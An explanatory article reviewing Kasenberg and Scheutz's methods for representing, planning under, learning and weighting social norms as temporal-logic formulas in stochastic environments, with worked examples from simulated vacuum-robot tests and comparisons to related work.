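# Kasenberg and Scheutz on temporal-logic norms: learning them, weighing them and resolving their conflicts

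## Norms as temporal-logic formulas in an uncertain world

In 2017 and 2018, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University published methods for artificial agents that represent social and moral norms as explicit logical formulas. A norm is a rule the agent should obey, such as keeping a room clean or not interrupting a phone call. One method chooses what to do when the agent cannot obey all its norms at once. Another infers a norm from the behaviour of someone who follows it, and a third estimates how much each norm matters to the agent observed. The formulas are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The agents act in a world where the same action can have different outcomes.

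### The authors and their papers

Scheutz directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts and holds doctorates in philosophy and in cognitive and computer science, according to the laboratory's *Our Team* page. The laboratory works on robots that people can instruct in ordinary language and that learn missing knowledge from people. According to Tufts University's *Research* page, such robots should also be able to justify their behaviour by norms and ethical principles. Kasenberg joined as a doctoral student in 2015, with Scheutz as adviser. In a CV from those years, Kasenberg describes the ultimate goal as developing "morally competent artificial agents".

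Kasenberg and Scheutz first released a preprint on conflicting norms in June 2017. That December they presented norm inference at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control (CDC), a control-engineering meeting, in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017). The finished work on conflict, *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2018), appeared at AAAI, a large general AI conference. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018), on the weights of norms, appeared at the first AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society (AIES). *Stochastic Planning with Conflicting Temporal Logic Goals* (2017) sets out the same mathematics of conflict for "goals" instead of "norms", since the mathematics does not depend on the rules being moral ones.

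Kasenberg and Scheutz require a representation of norms to be context-dependent, communicable and learnable. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) provide some evidence for the first requirement in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, where they report that 95% of the norms people named for everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, were specific to the scene. If norms are communicable, people can state them to the agent, and the agent can cite them when someone questions its behaviour. Norms should be learnable because, as Kasenberg (2018) points out in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, people may have too many to program in advance, and norms vary between cultures and over time.

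### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation, is the obvious first candidate for a formal language of norms. It adds to ordinary logic an operator O, read "it ought to be that", but it handles conflicts between norms badly. Goble (2009), in *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'*, starts from the observation that such conflicts seem common, yet they are impossible in standard deontic logic. The standard system contains a principle that a thing and its opposite cannot both be obligatory. Two conflicting obligations therefore produce a contradiction, from which anything follows in classical logic.

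Dropping that principle does not solve the problem. Nair, in *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations*, derives the same result from two rules that look harmless. Under the first, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, so a duty to drive below fifty miles an hour implies a duty to drive below a hundred. Under the second, for example, a citizen who ought to fight or do public service, and who ought not to fight, ought to do public service.

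Suppose a doctor ought to tell a patient the diagnosis but, because of a promise to the family, also ought not to tell. If the doctor ought to tell, then the doctor ought to tell or set fire to the ward, because the first statement implies the second. Since the doctor also ought not to tell, it follows that the doctor ought to set fire to the ward. The same argument works for any other act, so a single conflict makes everything obligatory. Kasenberg and Scheutz call this "normative explosion". Nair argues that no deontic logic can keep both of these inference rules and avoid it.

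Logicians have proposed various repairs, and Goble, who found several of them unsatisfactory, added a new logic. Kasenberg objects instead that the logical approaches generally assume a deterministic world, where each action has one certain outcome, and do not adapt easily to chance. The Tufts papers omit the operator O. A norm becomes a statement about how events unfold, which the agent tries to make true. The agent never infers one obligation from another, so the problem of the doctor's fire does not arise. Kasenberg concedes that without an operator for obligation, LTL cannot support complex reasoning about duties.

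### A world of chance and a language for time

The agent's world is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of acting under uncertainty. An MDP has a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability T(s, a, s′) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability depends only on the current state and action. Kasenberg and Scheutz use a labelled MDP, which adds a set of atomic propositions (plain statements such as "the room is clean") and a function L that gives the propositions true in each state.

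Most MDPs also have a reward function, which assigns a number to each transition, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. The Tufts papers leave out the reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that explains an observed agent's behaviour. According to Kasenberg and Scheutz, IRL algorithms typically search for the reward function that best separates the observed behaviour from random behaviour.

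An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of time steps, each with its set of true propositions. Besides "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" it has four operators:

| Operator | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ holds at the next step | The gate is shut one step from now: X shut |
| G φ | φ holds now and at every later step | Nobody ever smokes on the ward: G ¬smoking |
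| F φ | φ holds now or at some later step | The borrowed book goes back sooner or later: F returned |
| φ U ψ | φ holds until ψ does | Passengers stay seated until the belt sign goes off: seated U signOff |

The operators can be combined. G(opened → X shut) means that whenever someone opens the gate, it is shut at the next step. G(library → quiet) ties a norm to its context, which meets the first of the three demands. G F p means that p is true infinitely often. Prescriptions and prohibitions can be written this way, but permissions, which Malle and colleagues list as a third type of norm, cannot, because no sequence of events can violate one.

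### Planning for a single formula

Since a computer cannot read an infinite sequence to the end, it can instead run a finite-state machine alongside the agent. Every LTL formula has such a machine, called a deterministic Rabin automaton, which reads the set of true propositions at each time step and updates its state. It has one or more pairs of sets of states, (Fin, Inf), and accepts a sequence if, for at least one pair, it visits the states in Fin only finitely often and some state in Inf infinitely often.

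An automaton with two states is enough to represent G clean ("always clean"). It starts in q₀ and stays there as long as the room is clean. The first time the room is dirty, it moves to q₁ and stays there permanently. Fin contains q₁ and Inf contains q₀, so the automaton accepts exactly the sequences in which the room is never dirty.

The product MDP combines the world and the automaton. Each of its states is a pair (s, q), and when the world moves to s′, the automaton moves to the state determined by q and the label L(s′). The transition probabilities are those of the original MDP. The automaton state gives the agent memory. For example, whether the agent must shut the gate now depends on whether someone opened it a step ago, which q records but s may not.

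Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, used this construction to plan for one formula. They search the product MDP for regions where the agent, by restricting itself to certain actions, can stay forever and keep revisiting every state in the region. Such a region is called an "accepting maximal end component" if, for some pair, it contains no state from Fin and at least one from Inf. Once inside an accepting region, the agent can satisfy the formula with probability 1, so the best chance of satisfying the formula is the best chance of reaching such a region. To find it, they give every state inside an accepting region the value 1 and every state that cannot reach one the value 0. A linear program computes the values of the remaining states, and in each of those the agent takes an action that attains the value.

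Their worked example is a robot that picks up surveillance tasks in one part of a building and carries them out in two others. In one of those two, it has only a 0.8 chance per visit of seeing the event it is waiting for. The model of the building has 15 states and the automaton has 52, so their product has 780. The automaton's size is the main concern because in the worst case it is doubly exponential in the number of propositions, though Ding and colleagues cite studies in which many formulas produced automata of exponential size or smaller.

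The same scheme can handle several norms if they are joined with "and" into a single formula. This causes a problem when the norms conflict, meaning that the probability of obeying all of them at once is zero. For instance, a cleaning robot facing more dirt than its battery can handle cannot both vacuum without a break and keep its battery from running out. Every policy (rule for choosing actions) then has probability 0 of satisfying the formula, so every policy counts as optimal and the robot, as Kasenberg and Scheutz put it, "will act as if it has no goals". Ding and colleagues themselves note that in states from which no accepting region is reachable, the choice of action is arbitrary.

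A single norm can also leave the robot with no basis for choosing between actions. If the norm is "always clean" and somebody spills coffee, the automaton enters q₁ and stays there, so the method gives the robot no reason to mop up. This resembles normative explosion in deontic logic, where a conflict makes everything obligatory, except that in this kind of planning a conflict makes everything equally good.

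### Violation cost

The agent needs a measure of how badly a behaviour breaks a norm. The simplest measure would score a behaviour 0 if it satisfies the formula and 1 if it does not. Kasenberg and Scheutz reject this because, for a formula such as G p, a behaviour in which p is almost always true can get the same score as one in which p is never true. If p means that the house is clean, a house that is dirty for one afternoon in ten years would score the same as one that nobody ever cleans. Averaging the score over chance outcomes does not help, because the average is just the probability of failure, which in a conflict is 1 whatever the agent does.

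Their alternative is violation cost, which measures how much of a behaviour one would have to skip for the rest to satisfy the norm. Let τ be an infinite behaviour, φ the formula, N a set of time steps, and τ∖N what remains of τ without those steps. Then

Viol(τ) = the minimum of Σ γᵗ over the steps t in N, among all sets N for which τ∖N satisfies φ.

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes each later step count less than the one before. Take "always clean" with γ = 0.9, and a room that is dirty at steps 2 and 5, counting from 0. Satisfying the norm requires skipping both steps, and skipping any others would only increase the total, so the cost is 0.9² + 0.9⁵ = 0.81 + 0.59 = 1.40. The cost is 0 if the room is always clean and 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the maximum for any behaviour, if it is dirty at every step.

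Discounting keeps the sum finite, but it also means that later violations add less to the cost. If the same two dirty steps come at steps 20 and 50, the cost falls to 0.13. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less in this way.

When a norm concerns timing, the set of steps with the lowest cost to skip is not always the obvious one. Suppose that under G(opened → X shut) someone opens the gate at step 3 and it is not shut until step 5. Skipping step 3, the opening, would cost 0.73, but skipping step 4, the delay, would cost 0.66, so the violation cost is 0.66. If the gate stays open until step 6, skipping the whole delay would cost 1.25, so the violation cost is the 0.73 for skipping the opening. It would also be 0.73 if nobody ever shut the gate, so this formula does not distinguish a two-step delay from a gate left open for good. A system designer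 would have to notice this and write the norm differently.

No agent can search through every set of steps in an infinite future, so Kasenberg and Scheutz make skipping a step one of the agent's choices. At each step, along with its ordinary action, the agent chooses whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it keeps the norm, the automaton reads the new label and moves as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it is and the agent receives a penalty of 1, discounted by γᵗ. If norms have weights, the norm's weight w replaces the 1, so with a weight of 2 the total penalty for the two dirty steps above would be 2.80. In that example the agent suspends the norm at steps 2 and 5, the automaton never leaves q₀, and the norm is still in force at step 6. An extra dummy state before the start lets the agent suspend the norm at step 0 as well, in case the world begins in violation.

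Kasenberg and Scheutz also require the automaton's run to be accepting. Otherwise, if suspending has a cost and keeping has none, an agent that considered only these costs would always keep, let the automaton enter q₁, and incur no cost. In the norm-inference paper, they assign the maximum cost, 1/(1 − γ), to any product state that cannot reach an accepting region.

Robot planners had used "weighted skipping", which penalizes each skipped step, since at least 2013, in work that Kasenberg and Scheutz cite. Those methods dealt with finite sequences and were designed for worlds without chance. When the penalty is applied to infinite sequences in an MDP, the robot with the coffee stain has a reason to clean it up, because every further dirty step adds to the total.

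## Choosing an action when norms conflict

An agent that cannot obey all its norms can instead minimize violation cost. Kasenberg and Scheutz built a planning algorithm on this measure and tested it on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot. Most of the computation happens once, before the agent acts. After that, the agent looks up the action with the lowest violation cost and tracks its status under each norm.

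### Building the plan

The designer supplies each norm as an LTL formula with a positive weight. Each norm has its own Rabin automaton, and the product MDP combines the world with all the automata. The agent chooses "keep" or "suspend" separately for each norm, so with four norms every ordinary action, such as vacuuming, has 2⁴ = 16 versions.

Next, the algorithm looks for accepting regions. When norms conflict, an agent that cannot suspend them cannot reach one. Suspension creates new accepting regions, because the agent can keep an automaton in a good state for as long as it incurs the penalty.

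The algorithm finds the lowest expected cost by value iteration. This method starts with a guess for each state and repeatedly replaces it with the immediate cost of the best action plus γ times the expected value of the next state, until the numbers settle. It runs in two stages:

1. The algorithm treats each accepting region as a small world of its own and computes the lowest expected cost of staying in it forever.
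2. It then runs value iteration over the whole product MDP. States in accepting regions start with the values from the first stage, and all others start with the highest possible cost, the sum of the weights divided by 1 − γ. States that cannot reach an accepting region keep this maximum, which steers the agent away from them.

For each state, the method finds the set of actions that violate the norms least. If several actions tie, another algorithm can choose among them, for instance to collect reward. The norms therefore take precedence over the agent's other goals.

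### When the cheapest actions break a norm

The agent incurs a penalty only when it suspends a norm, so a plan can avoid penalties at every step and still break a norm in the long run. Suppose a hotel robot must keep checking a fire door (G F checked) and must never wake the guest who sleeps beside the door. Every check wakes the guest, so the robot would have to suspend the second norm each time. If the robot never checks the door, it breaks the first norm but incurs no penalty, because it could always check later and so no single step breaks that norm.

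Kasenberg and Scheutz offer two repairs. In the first, with a small probability ε, the agent takes a random action from those allowed in the region, and otherwise it takes a lowest-cost action. It then visits every state in the region infinitely often, but sometimes incurs more cost than necessary. The second repair deletes all but the lowest-cost actions and searches for accepting regions among what remains. Inside such a region, the agent can follow the lowest-cost actions and satisfy the norms without random steps.

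The second repair performed better in practice and was enough in every domain they tried. But it would not help the hotel robot, because every check has a cost. None of the lowest-cost actions leads to a check, so only random actions would send the robot to the door.

### Revising past suspensions

The agent chooses "keep" or "suspend" before it sees the outcome of its action. If the vacuum robot keeps "always clean" and somebody drops crumbs at that moment, the robot would have no reason to clean up, as with the spilled coffee.

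To prevent this, the agent reconsiders its past choices of "keep" and "suspend" after every observation. In this case the robot now counts the norm as suspended at the moment of the spill, accepts a cost of 1, and carries on cleaning. The agent does not have to search its whole history each time. It maintains a list of the product states that fit what has happened, with the lowest cost of reaching each one, and updates the list at every step. It then takes its current state to be the one that minimizes

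cost so far + γᵗ⁺¹ × lowest expected future cost,

leaving out any state that cannot reach an accepting region.

Revision also matters for norms about timing, such as the one about shutting the gate. The penalty for delay grows the longer the gate stays open, and the agent can switch to suspending the opening instead. The planning stage ignores such revisions, so it can overestimate the agent's final penalty.

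### Four tests with a vacuum robot

The simulated robot looks after two rooms and must dock to recharge. A person moves between the rooms with probability 0.125 per step and, except in the last test, makes a new mess with probability 0.2 per step. Kasenberg and Scheutz set γ to 0.99, so a violation about 69 steps ahead counts half as much as one now. The last column of the table gives the penalty for suspending each norm forever, which is its weight divided by 1 − γ.

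| Norm | Weight | Cost if suspended forever |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 | 100 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 | 500 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 | 20,000 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |

In the first test, the robot has only the cleaning norm. It cannot obey this norm perfectly because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. The robot vacuums for as long as it can and then docks, since it could never clean again if its battery died.

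The second test adds a puddle that would damage the robot if it vacuumed there, along with the norm against damage. The puddle evaporates in three steps, so the penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, while the penalty for damage is 200. The robot waits, and if the person makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, it goes there to clean.

In the third test, broken glass on the floor damages the robot if it vacuums and injures the person each time they enter the room. The robot now also has the norm against injury, but it cannot warn anyone. Ignoring the glass for a single step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, while vacuuming carries a penalty of 200, so the robot vacuums.

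The fourth test again involves broken glass, but here the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone. Reaching the person takes one step, and the call is still continuing by then with probability 0.8. The expected cost of interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. After the warning, the robot leaves the glass where it is and suspends the cleaning norm forever, which adds 100. The total of 103.96 is below the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call.

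The paper refers to its Scenario 2, the puddle, for the costs of the other options, but the figures are in Scenario 3. The cost of 5,001 for ignoring the glass does not carry over exactly, because the person in this scenario stays in place during a call. Ignoring the glass would still be by far the worst choice, since the person will probably hang up eventually and walk into the room.

Kasenberg reports that the results in all the simulated domains matched the authors' intuition about the right behaviour. This is weak evidence that the method would suit other people or other situations, because the authors also designed the scenarios and chose the weights, and the tests did not compare the robot's choices with other people's judgements. The tests do show that the algorithm can turn a set of weights into sensible behaviour when outcomes depend partly on chance.

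### How much depends on the discount

The outcome of the fourth test depends on γ as well as on the weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz used γ = 0.99 throughout. If γ were 0.995 instead, the violation total for warning the person would be 5 × 0.995 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.995) = 3.98 + 200 = 203.98. The total for vacuuming would still be 200, so the robot would vacuum the glass and damage itself. The robot's choice changes at a γ of about 0.9949.

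A designer therefore needs both the weights and the discount factor γ to tell how two norms compare. The norms on cleaning, damage to the robot and injury have weights of 1, 200 and 40,000. At γ = 0.99, breaking a norm forever counts as much as breaking it 100 times now, so a single immediate injury (40,000) outweighs permanent damage to the robot (20,000). At γ = 0.995, breaking a norm forever counts as much as breaking it 200 times now, so the two are equal.

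Kasenberg and Scheutz see problems with the alternatives to discounting too. A planner with a fixed time limit would be similarly short-sighted. One that minimized the average cost per step over an infinite future would ignore temporary violations. They suggest that a hybrid might work better.

Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020) later dropped the discount from the cost in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*. Their newer planner handles behaviour that ends and scores each formula only once, as satisfied or not. This brings back the all-or-nothing measure that violation cost was meant to replace. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) also avoids discounting norm violations, by assuming a finite horizon, which has to be long enough to include the consequences that matter.

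### Changing the norms instead of weighing them

Some alternative methods remove the conflict before the agent plans. In norm curtailment, a program narrows the scope of one norm so that it no longer applies in the same situations as the other. For example, a ban on sharing information might get an exception for one item that everyone must share.

Norm conflicts can also be resolved with defeasible logic, in which new information can defeat an earlier conclusion. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, list three common rules of thumb, which favor the more specific norm, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. If your sister says that you must help her cook on Monday, and later that you cannot help in the morning, then under their calculus helping on Monday morning is forbidden, because the later statement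 takes precedence.

This works well when people change their minds or add exceptions. A planner based on violation cost would treat the two statements as separate norms and penalize the agent for breaking one of them, unless somebody rewrote the first. But the norms against damage and injury are compatible in themselves, and they conflict here only because there is broken glass on the floor. It would be strange if the robot's choice between them depended on which one it had heard last. The robot needs to consider how likely an injury is and how much it matters, and the three rules of thumb do not take probability into account.

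### Weights or strict priorities

In *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning*, Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2017) more directly challenge the practice of adding up violations. They warn of "additive fallacies", in which enough minor violations count as worse than one serious violation. They give the example of official secrets, where leaking one document of a higher classification is always worse than leaking any number from a lower one. Their planner sorts outcomes into levels of severity and minimizes the most serious failures first. They applied it to a harbour patrol in which a drone should keep its location hidden, but should reveal it if no other agent can intercept an unauthorized boat.

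The vacuum robot's weights allow the trade-off they object to. A 0.4% chance of injuring a person has an expected weight of 0.004 × 40,000 = 160, which is less than the 200 for certain damage to the robot, so the robot would accept that risk to avoid the damage. The 2018 paper discusses a strict ordering of norms, with weights only among norms of equal rank, but its algorithm uses only weights. Kasenberg and colleagues added strict priorities in the 2020 planner. They tested it on a shopping robot for which the ban on shoplifting ranks above the goal of bringing home the goods. If the robot has no money, it leaves the shop without them.

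A planner can rank rules strictly and still take into account how severe each violation is. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a planner for autonomous vehicles that measures violations in both space and time. It is meant for situations such as a broken-down vehicle that a car can pass only by leaving its lane. The planner combines the measurements into a single number while preserving the order of the rules, so that standard optimization software can handle them.

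However, strict priority can stop an agent from acting at all when outcomes are uncertain. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) give the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. The car never leaves the garage, because that is the only way to avoid all risk of a collision. Weights avoid this result because a very small risk adds only a small expected penalty. The additive approach of the 2018 paper therefore seems the better starting point for agents that cannot eliminate risk, provided that someone can find reasonable weights.

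Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan showed in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) how to calculate norms' weights from a strict priority order. Their algorithm finds the smallest punishments that make an agent follow the order while it pursues its own reward. In one test, a travelling merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas. The algorithm gave the market norm a weight of 15.5 and the danger norm a weight of 57.5. A person setting the weights by hand would probably have given the higher-ranked norm the larger number. The merchant crossed one dangerous area because it could not reach the market otherwise, but avoided a second even though the route through it offered more resources.

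Neufeld and colleagues (2026) relax the strict order. The designer ranks the norms and chooses a number b that controls how much more each rank counts than the one below. A large b approximates strict priority, while a b close to 1 makes the ranks nearly equal. In one of their tests, raising b improved obedience to the higher-ranked norm slightly but led to many more violations of the lower-ranked one. The designer no longer has to set every weight by hand, but still has to decide how many violations of one norm to accept for better obedience to another.

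### More norms and less knowledge

The 2018 algorithm needs time and memory that grow exponentially with the number of norms. With 20 norms, there would be more than a million (2²⁰) combinations of "keep" and "suspend" for every ordinary action, and the automata also multiply the number of states. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that even moderately sized sets of norms quickly become intractable, and they suggest looking for heuristics that pick out the norms likely to matter in a given situation. The 2020 planner still scales exponentially with the number of norms, and Kasenberg and colleagues call it "impractical for nontrivial domains" on a poster about the planner.

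Both planners also need to know the probability of every outcome in advance. The merchant in the 2025 work does not need these probabilities, because it learns by trial and error. The method of Neufeld and colleagues also covers permissions, which LTL formulas cannot express as norms. In another test, the merchant received a punishment of 88.1 for cutting wood. Once a permission came into force, it also received a bonus of 88.1, which cancelled the punishment.

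They also note that the 2018 paper does not mention duties that arise when an agent breaks another norm. In a standard example, a holiday cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. Violation cost can probably handle this case if the designer writes two norms, G ¬fence and G(fence → white). A white fence then breaks only the first norm, while a red fence breaks both.

Calculating the merchant's weights for two norms took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory. The 2026 system of Neufeld and colleagues replaces this calculation with a search and uses neural networks to avoid storing a value for every state. They tested it in the video game Pac-Man with two conflicting norms. One forbade eating ghosts, and the other, which ranked higher, required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before reaching a score of 100.

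With the better of two learning algorithms, the agent broke the higher-ranked norm in about 4% of games and ate 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the one ghost that the conflict forces it to eat. With the same algorithm but no norms, the agent broke the higher-ranked norm in 73% of games and ate 3.64 ghosts per game. Obeying the norms reduced the average score from 1,498 to 909.

The system can therefore handle a much larger world than the vacuum robot's, but the tests involved at most three norms at a time. The search for weights used 100 trials with five trained agents each, and training one agent could take about five hours on one processor core. The system also relies on correct labels for what is true in each state. When the agent had to learn from images of the game, training failed for the conflicting norms.

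An agent may also be wrong about the facts that determine which norms apply. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) addresses this with a logic in which norms can depend on what agents believe. The agent chooses the decision with the lowest weighted sum of norm violations, judged either by its own beliefs or by the actual facts. Under certain conditions the two judgements agree, and the agent can use existing optimization software to solve the problem.

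Their logic restores the obligation operator that the Tufts papers left out. It avoids normative explosion by allowing obligations only for single items, so a duty to tell the patient never implies a duty to tell the patient or set fire to the ward. But it has no operators for time, and the designer still has to choose the weights.

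## Learning norms and their weights from behaviour

The planner for conflicting norms needs a person to write every norm and choose every weight. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's 2017 conference paper, an apprentice instead watches a demonstrator and searches for the LTL formula that best explains the demonstrator's behaviour.

### Comparing the demonstrator with chance

A demonstration is a finite sequence of states and actions. A formula must do more than fit the demonstration, since G true ("always true") fits everything. The apprentice therefore looks for a short formula that the demonstrator satisfies much better than an agent choosing its actions at random. Length is the number of symbols, so G F clean has length 3. Kasenberg and Scheutz credit this pairing of fit and length to earlier work on finite-state machines. They add a measure of fit, based on violation cost, that works when outcomes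 depend on chance.

For each candidate formula, the apprentice builds the automaton and the product MDP. It then computes the expected violation cost V of random behaviour by repeating the following update until the values settle:

V(s, q) ← average over actions and outcomes s′ of min{1 + γV(s′, q), γV(s′, q′)}

Here q′ is the state the automaton moves to after reading s′. The first option in the brackets suspends the norm for that step, and the second keeps it. This choice comes after the outcome, unlike in the planner. Like the planner, the apprentice requires the probability of every outcome. It also requires full observation of the state of the world.

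### What happened and what the demonstrator expected

The state-based score looks only at the states the demonstrator passed through, or "what actually happened". The apprentice finds the cheapest way to keep or suspend the norm at each step of the demonstration. It then has to assume something about what comes next, because violation cost applies to infinite behaviour and the demonstration stops. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the demonstrator acts randomly from then on. They admit that this is probably wrong, but assuming continued obedience would make every formula look better than it should. For m demonstrations, the score is

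sum over demonstrations of (cost so far + γᵀ⁺¹ × cost of random behaviour afterwards) − m × cost of random behaviour from the start,

where T is the last step of each demonstration. A lower score is better, and a negative one means that the demonstrator did better than chance.

This score doesn't account for people who try to obey a norm and fail. The action-based score instead reflects "what the agent expected to happen". The apprentice records which actions the demonstrator took in each product state, then models an agent that chooses only among those actions in those states and among all available actions everywhere else. The score is this agent's expected violation cost minus that of a fully random agent. Every possible outcome of an action therefore counts in proportion to its probability, whether or not it occurred.

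### Searching for formulas

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length, so there are far too many to test. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead used genetic programming, which evolves a population of formulas by swapping parts between them, changing symbols at random, and favouring those with better scores. They did 20 runs for each score, each with a population of 100 over 50 generations. They considered only formulas that begin with G, which means "always".

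The search returns several formulas because a better fit tends to require a longer formula. A formula is Pareto-efficient if no other formula in the run does at least as well on both measures and better on one. The method does not choose among the efficient formulas, so a designer has to decide how much extra length a better fit is worth.

### SlimChance: trying and failing

The first test world, SlimChance, has a good state and a bad state. The action "try" leads to the good state with probability 0.01 and otherwise to the bad one, while "not try" always leads to the bad state. The demonstrator's norm is G good, so it tries at every step. In three demonstrations of ten steps each, it reached the good state once.

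With the state-based score, the correct formula was Pareto-efficient in only 2 of the 20 runs. In the other 18, the search returned G false ("always false"), a norm that nobody can obey. The two formulas are equally long, and the paper reports a score of −0.314 for both.

By the definition of violation cost, "always good" and "always false" should not tie. Every behaviour breaks an impossible norm equally badly, so "always false" should score 0, and the demonstrator's one lucky success should bring "always good" below that. The implementation may therefore partly explain the result, but the problem does not depend on it. The demonstrator had a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of never succeeding in 30 tries. In that case "always good" would have scored worse than "always false", because even a random agent sometimes succeeds.

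With the action-based score, G good was Pareto-efficient in all 20 runs. The demonstrator always tries, while a random agent tries half the time, so the demonstrator has a 1% chance of success at each step compared with the random agent's 0.5%. This difference is enough to reveal the norm.

Some of the other efficient formulas had better (lower) scores than the true norm, G good. G(good ∨ X good), "always good now or at the next step", scored −0.940, while G good scored −0.462. Under this weaker norm, a single success satisfies the requirement for two steps, which roughly doubles the demonstrator's advantage over chance. A designer who chose by fit alone would therefore have picked the wrong norm. The true norm remained efficient because it is shorter.

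### CleaningWorld: one behaviour, several norms

The second test world is deterministic and has 77 states. A vacuum robot starts with five units of dirt and three units of battery, and can vacuum, dock, undock or wait. Its norm, G((X vacuum) U clean), requires it to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. The robot can't obey this perfectly with its limited battery, so it vacuums twice, recharges, then does the same again. All three demonstrations were identical, so the apprentice in effect saw a single sequence of ten actions.

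| Formula | Length | State-based score | Action-based score | Runs in which it was efficient (state-based, action-based) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G clean | 2 | −208.70 | −72.74 | 20, 20 |
| G F clean | 3 | −216.91 | −75.16 | 20, 20 |
| G((X vacuum) U clean), the true norm | 5 | −215.79 | −75.11 | 0, 0 |
| G((X clean) ∨ vacuum) | 5 | −217.41 | −75.65 | 2, 2 |

The search generated the true norm but never returned it. G F clean, "always eventually clean", is shorter and scores better on both measures. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simpler formulas, especially G clean, may describe the robot better than the formula that produced its behaviour, because they lead to the same actions.

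That defence is fair if the aim is to summarize what the robot did, but weaker if another agent will adopt the norm, because formulas that agree in one world can differ in another. An agent that follows "always eventually clean" can put off vacuuming for a year without breaking its norm. One that follows "always clean" may use a mop if it has one, whereas the original norm requires the vacuum.

The room is also never clean during the demonstrations, which end with one unit of dirt left. "Always clean" still scores well because the robot finishes with a charged battery and so little dirt left that even random behaviour from there could finish the cleaning. The apprentice can tell that the robot is making progress towards a clean room, but one short demonstration gives little evidence of which rule the robot follows on the way.

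Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that an apprentice could ask for demonstrations in new or slightly altered worlds. In CleaningWorld, a demonstration in a room with both a mop and a vacuum would be useful.

### Nine hours for a small room

An average run on CleaningWorld took about 5 hours 19 minutes with the state-based score and 9 hours 9 minutes with the action-based one. On SlimChance, the averages were about three and six minutes, respectively. A run evaluates roughly 5,000 formulas (100 in each of 50 generations), so in a nine-hour run each formula takes six to seven seconds. For each one, the program builds an automaton and computes the cost of random behaviour, and the action-based score needs a second such computation. The time for a single update grows with the square of the number of world states and in proportion to the number of automaton states and actions. Kasenberg and Scheutz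 conclude that the method is "certainly intractable" for much larger problems.

The search also wastes effort because it manipulates symbols without regard to their meaning. One of the efficient formulas for CleaningWorld was G((G true) U clean), which is a longer way of writing G F clean. The search kept it because its computed score was better by 0.0003, which can only be numerical error.

Both test norms could also be written as simple reward functions, and Kasenberg and Scheutz expected IRL to find those faster. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) later compared the two approaches directly in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*.

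### Estimating the weights

An apprentice that has learned several norms still needs to know which matter more when they conflict. Inverse norm conflict resolution, which Kasenberg and Scheutz presented in 2018, takes the norms as given and computes their weights from demonstrations. In Kasenberg's outline, the algorithm works out which actions the demonstrator takes in each product state, called the observed policy. The planner for conflicting norms computes the optimal policy for any trial set of weights, and the algorithm adjusts the weights until this policy is as close as possible to the observed one.

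It measures closeness by relative entropy. For two probability distributions p and r over actions, this is the sum of p(a) × ln(p(a)/r(a)), and it is zero only if the two are identical. Suppose p gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%. The relative entropy is 0.37 if r gives them 50% each, but only 0.04 if r gives them 80% and 20%. The algorithm reduces relative entropy using gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers it fastest, and fixed-point iteration, which repeats a calculation on its own result until the result stops changing.

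How precisely behaviour can reveal a weight depends on the choices the demonstrator faces. In the earlier test with broken glass, the robot interrupted a phone call to warn someone and did not damage itself by vacuuming. That choice is optimal whenever

0.792 × weight of not interrupting + 100 × weight of cleaning < weight of avoiding damage.

An observer who already knew that cleaning has a weight of 1 and damage a weight of 200 could conclude only that the weight of not interrupting, which was actually 5, is below about 126. Doubling all three weights would not change the robot's behaviour, so an observer can learn only their ratios from demonstrations. To narrow the range, the observer would have to see the robot act in situations where the penalties are closer to balanced.

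Kasenberg leaves the problem of learning norms and their weights together to future work. Simply combining the two existing methods would not solve it, because norm inference returns competing formulas from which a designer should pick one, while the weight algorithm needs the full list of norms from the start. When a demonstrator has several norms, its behaviour may also be a compromise that satisfies none of them, which makes each norm harder to infer on its own.

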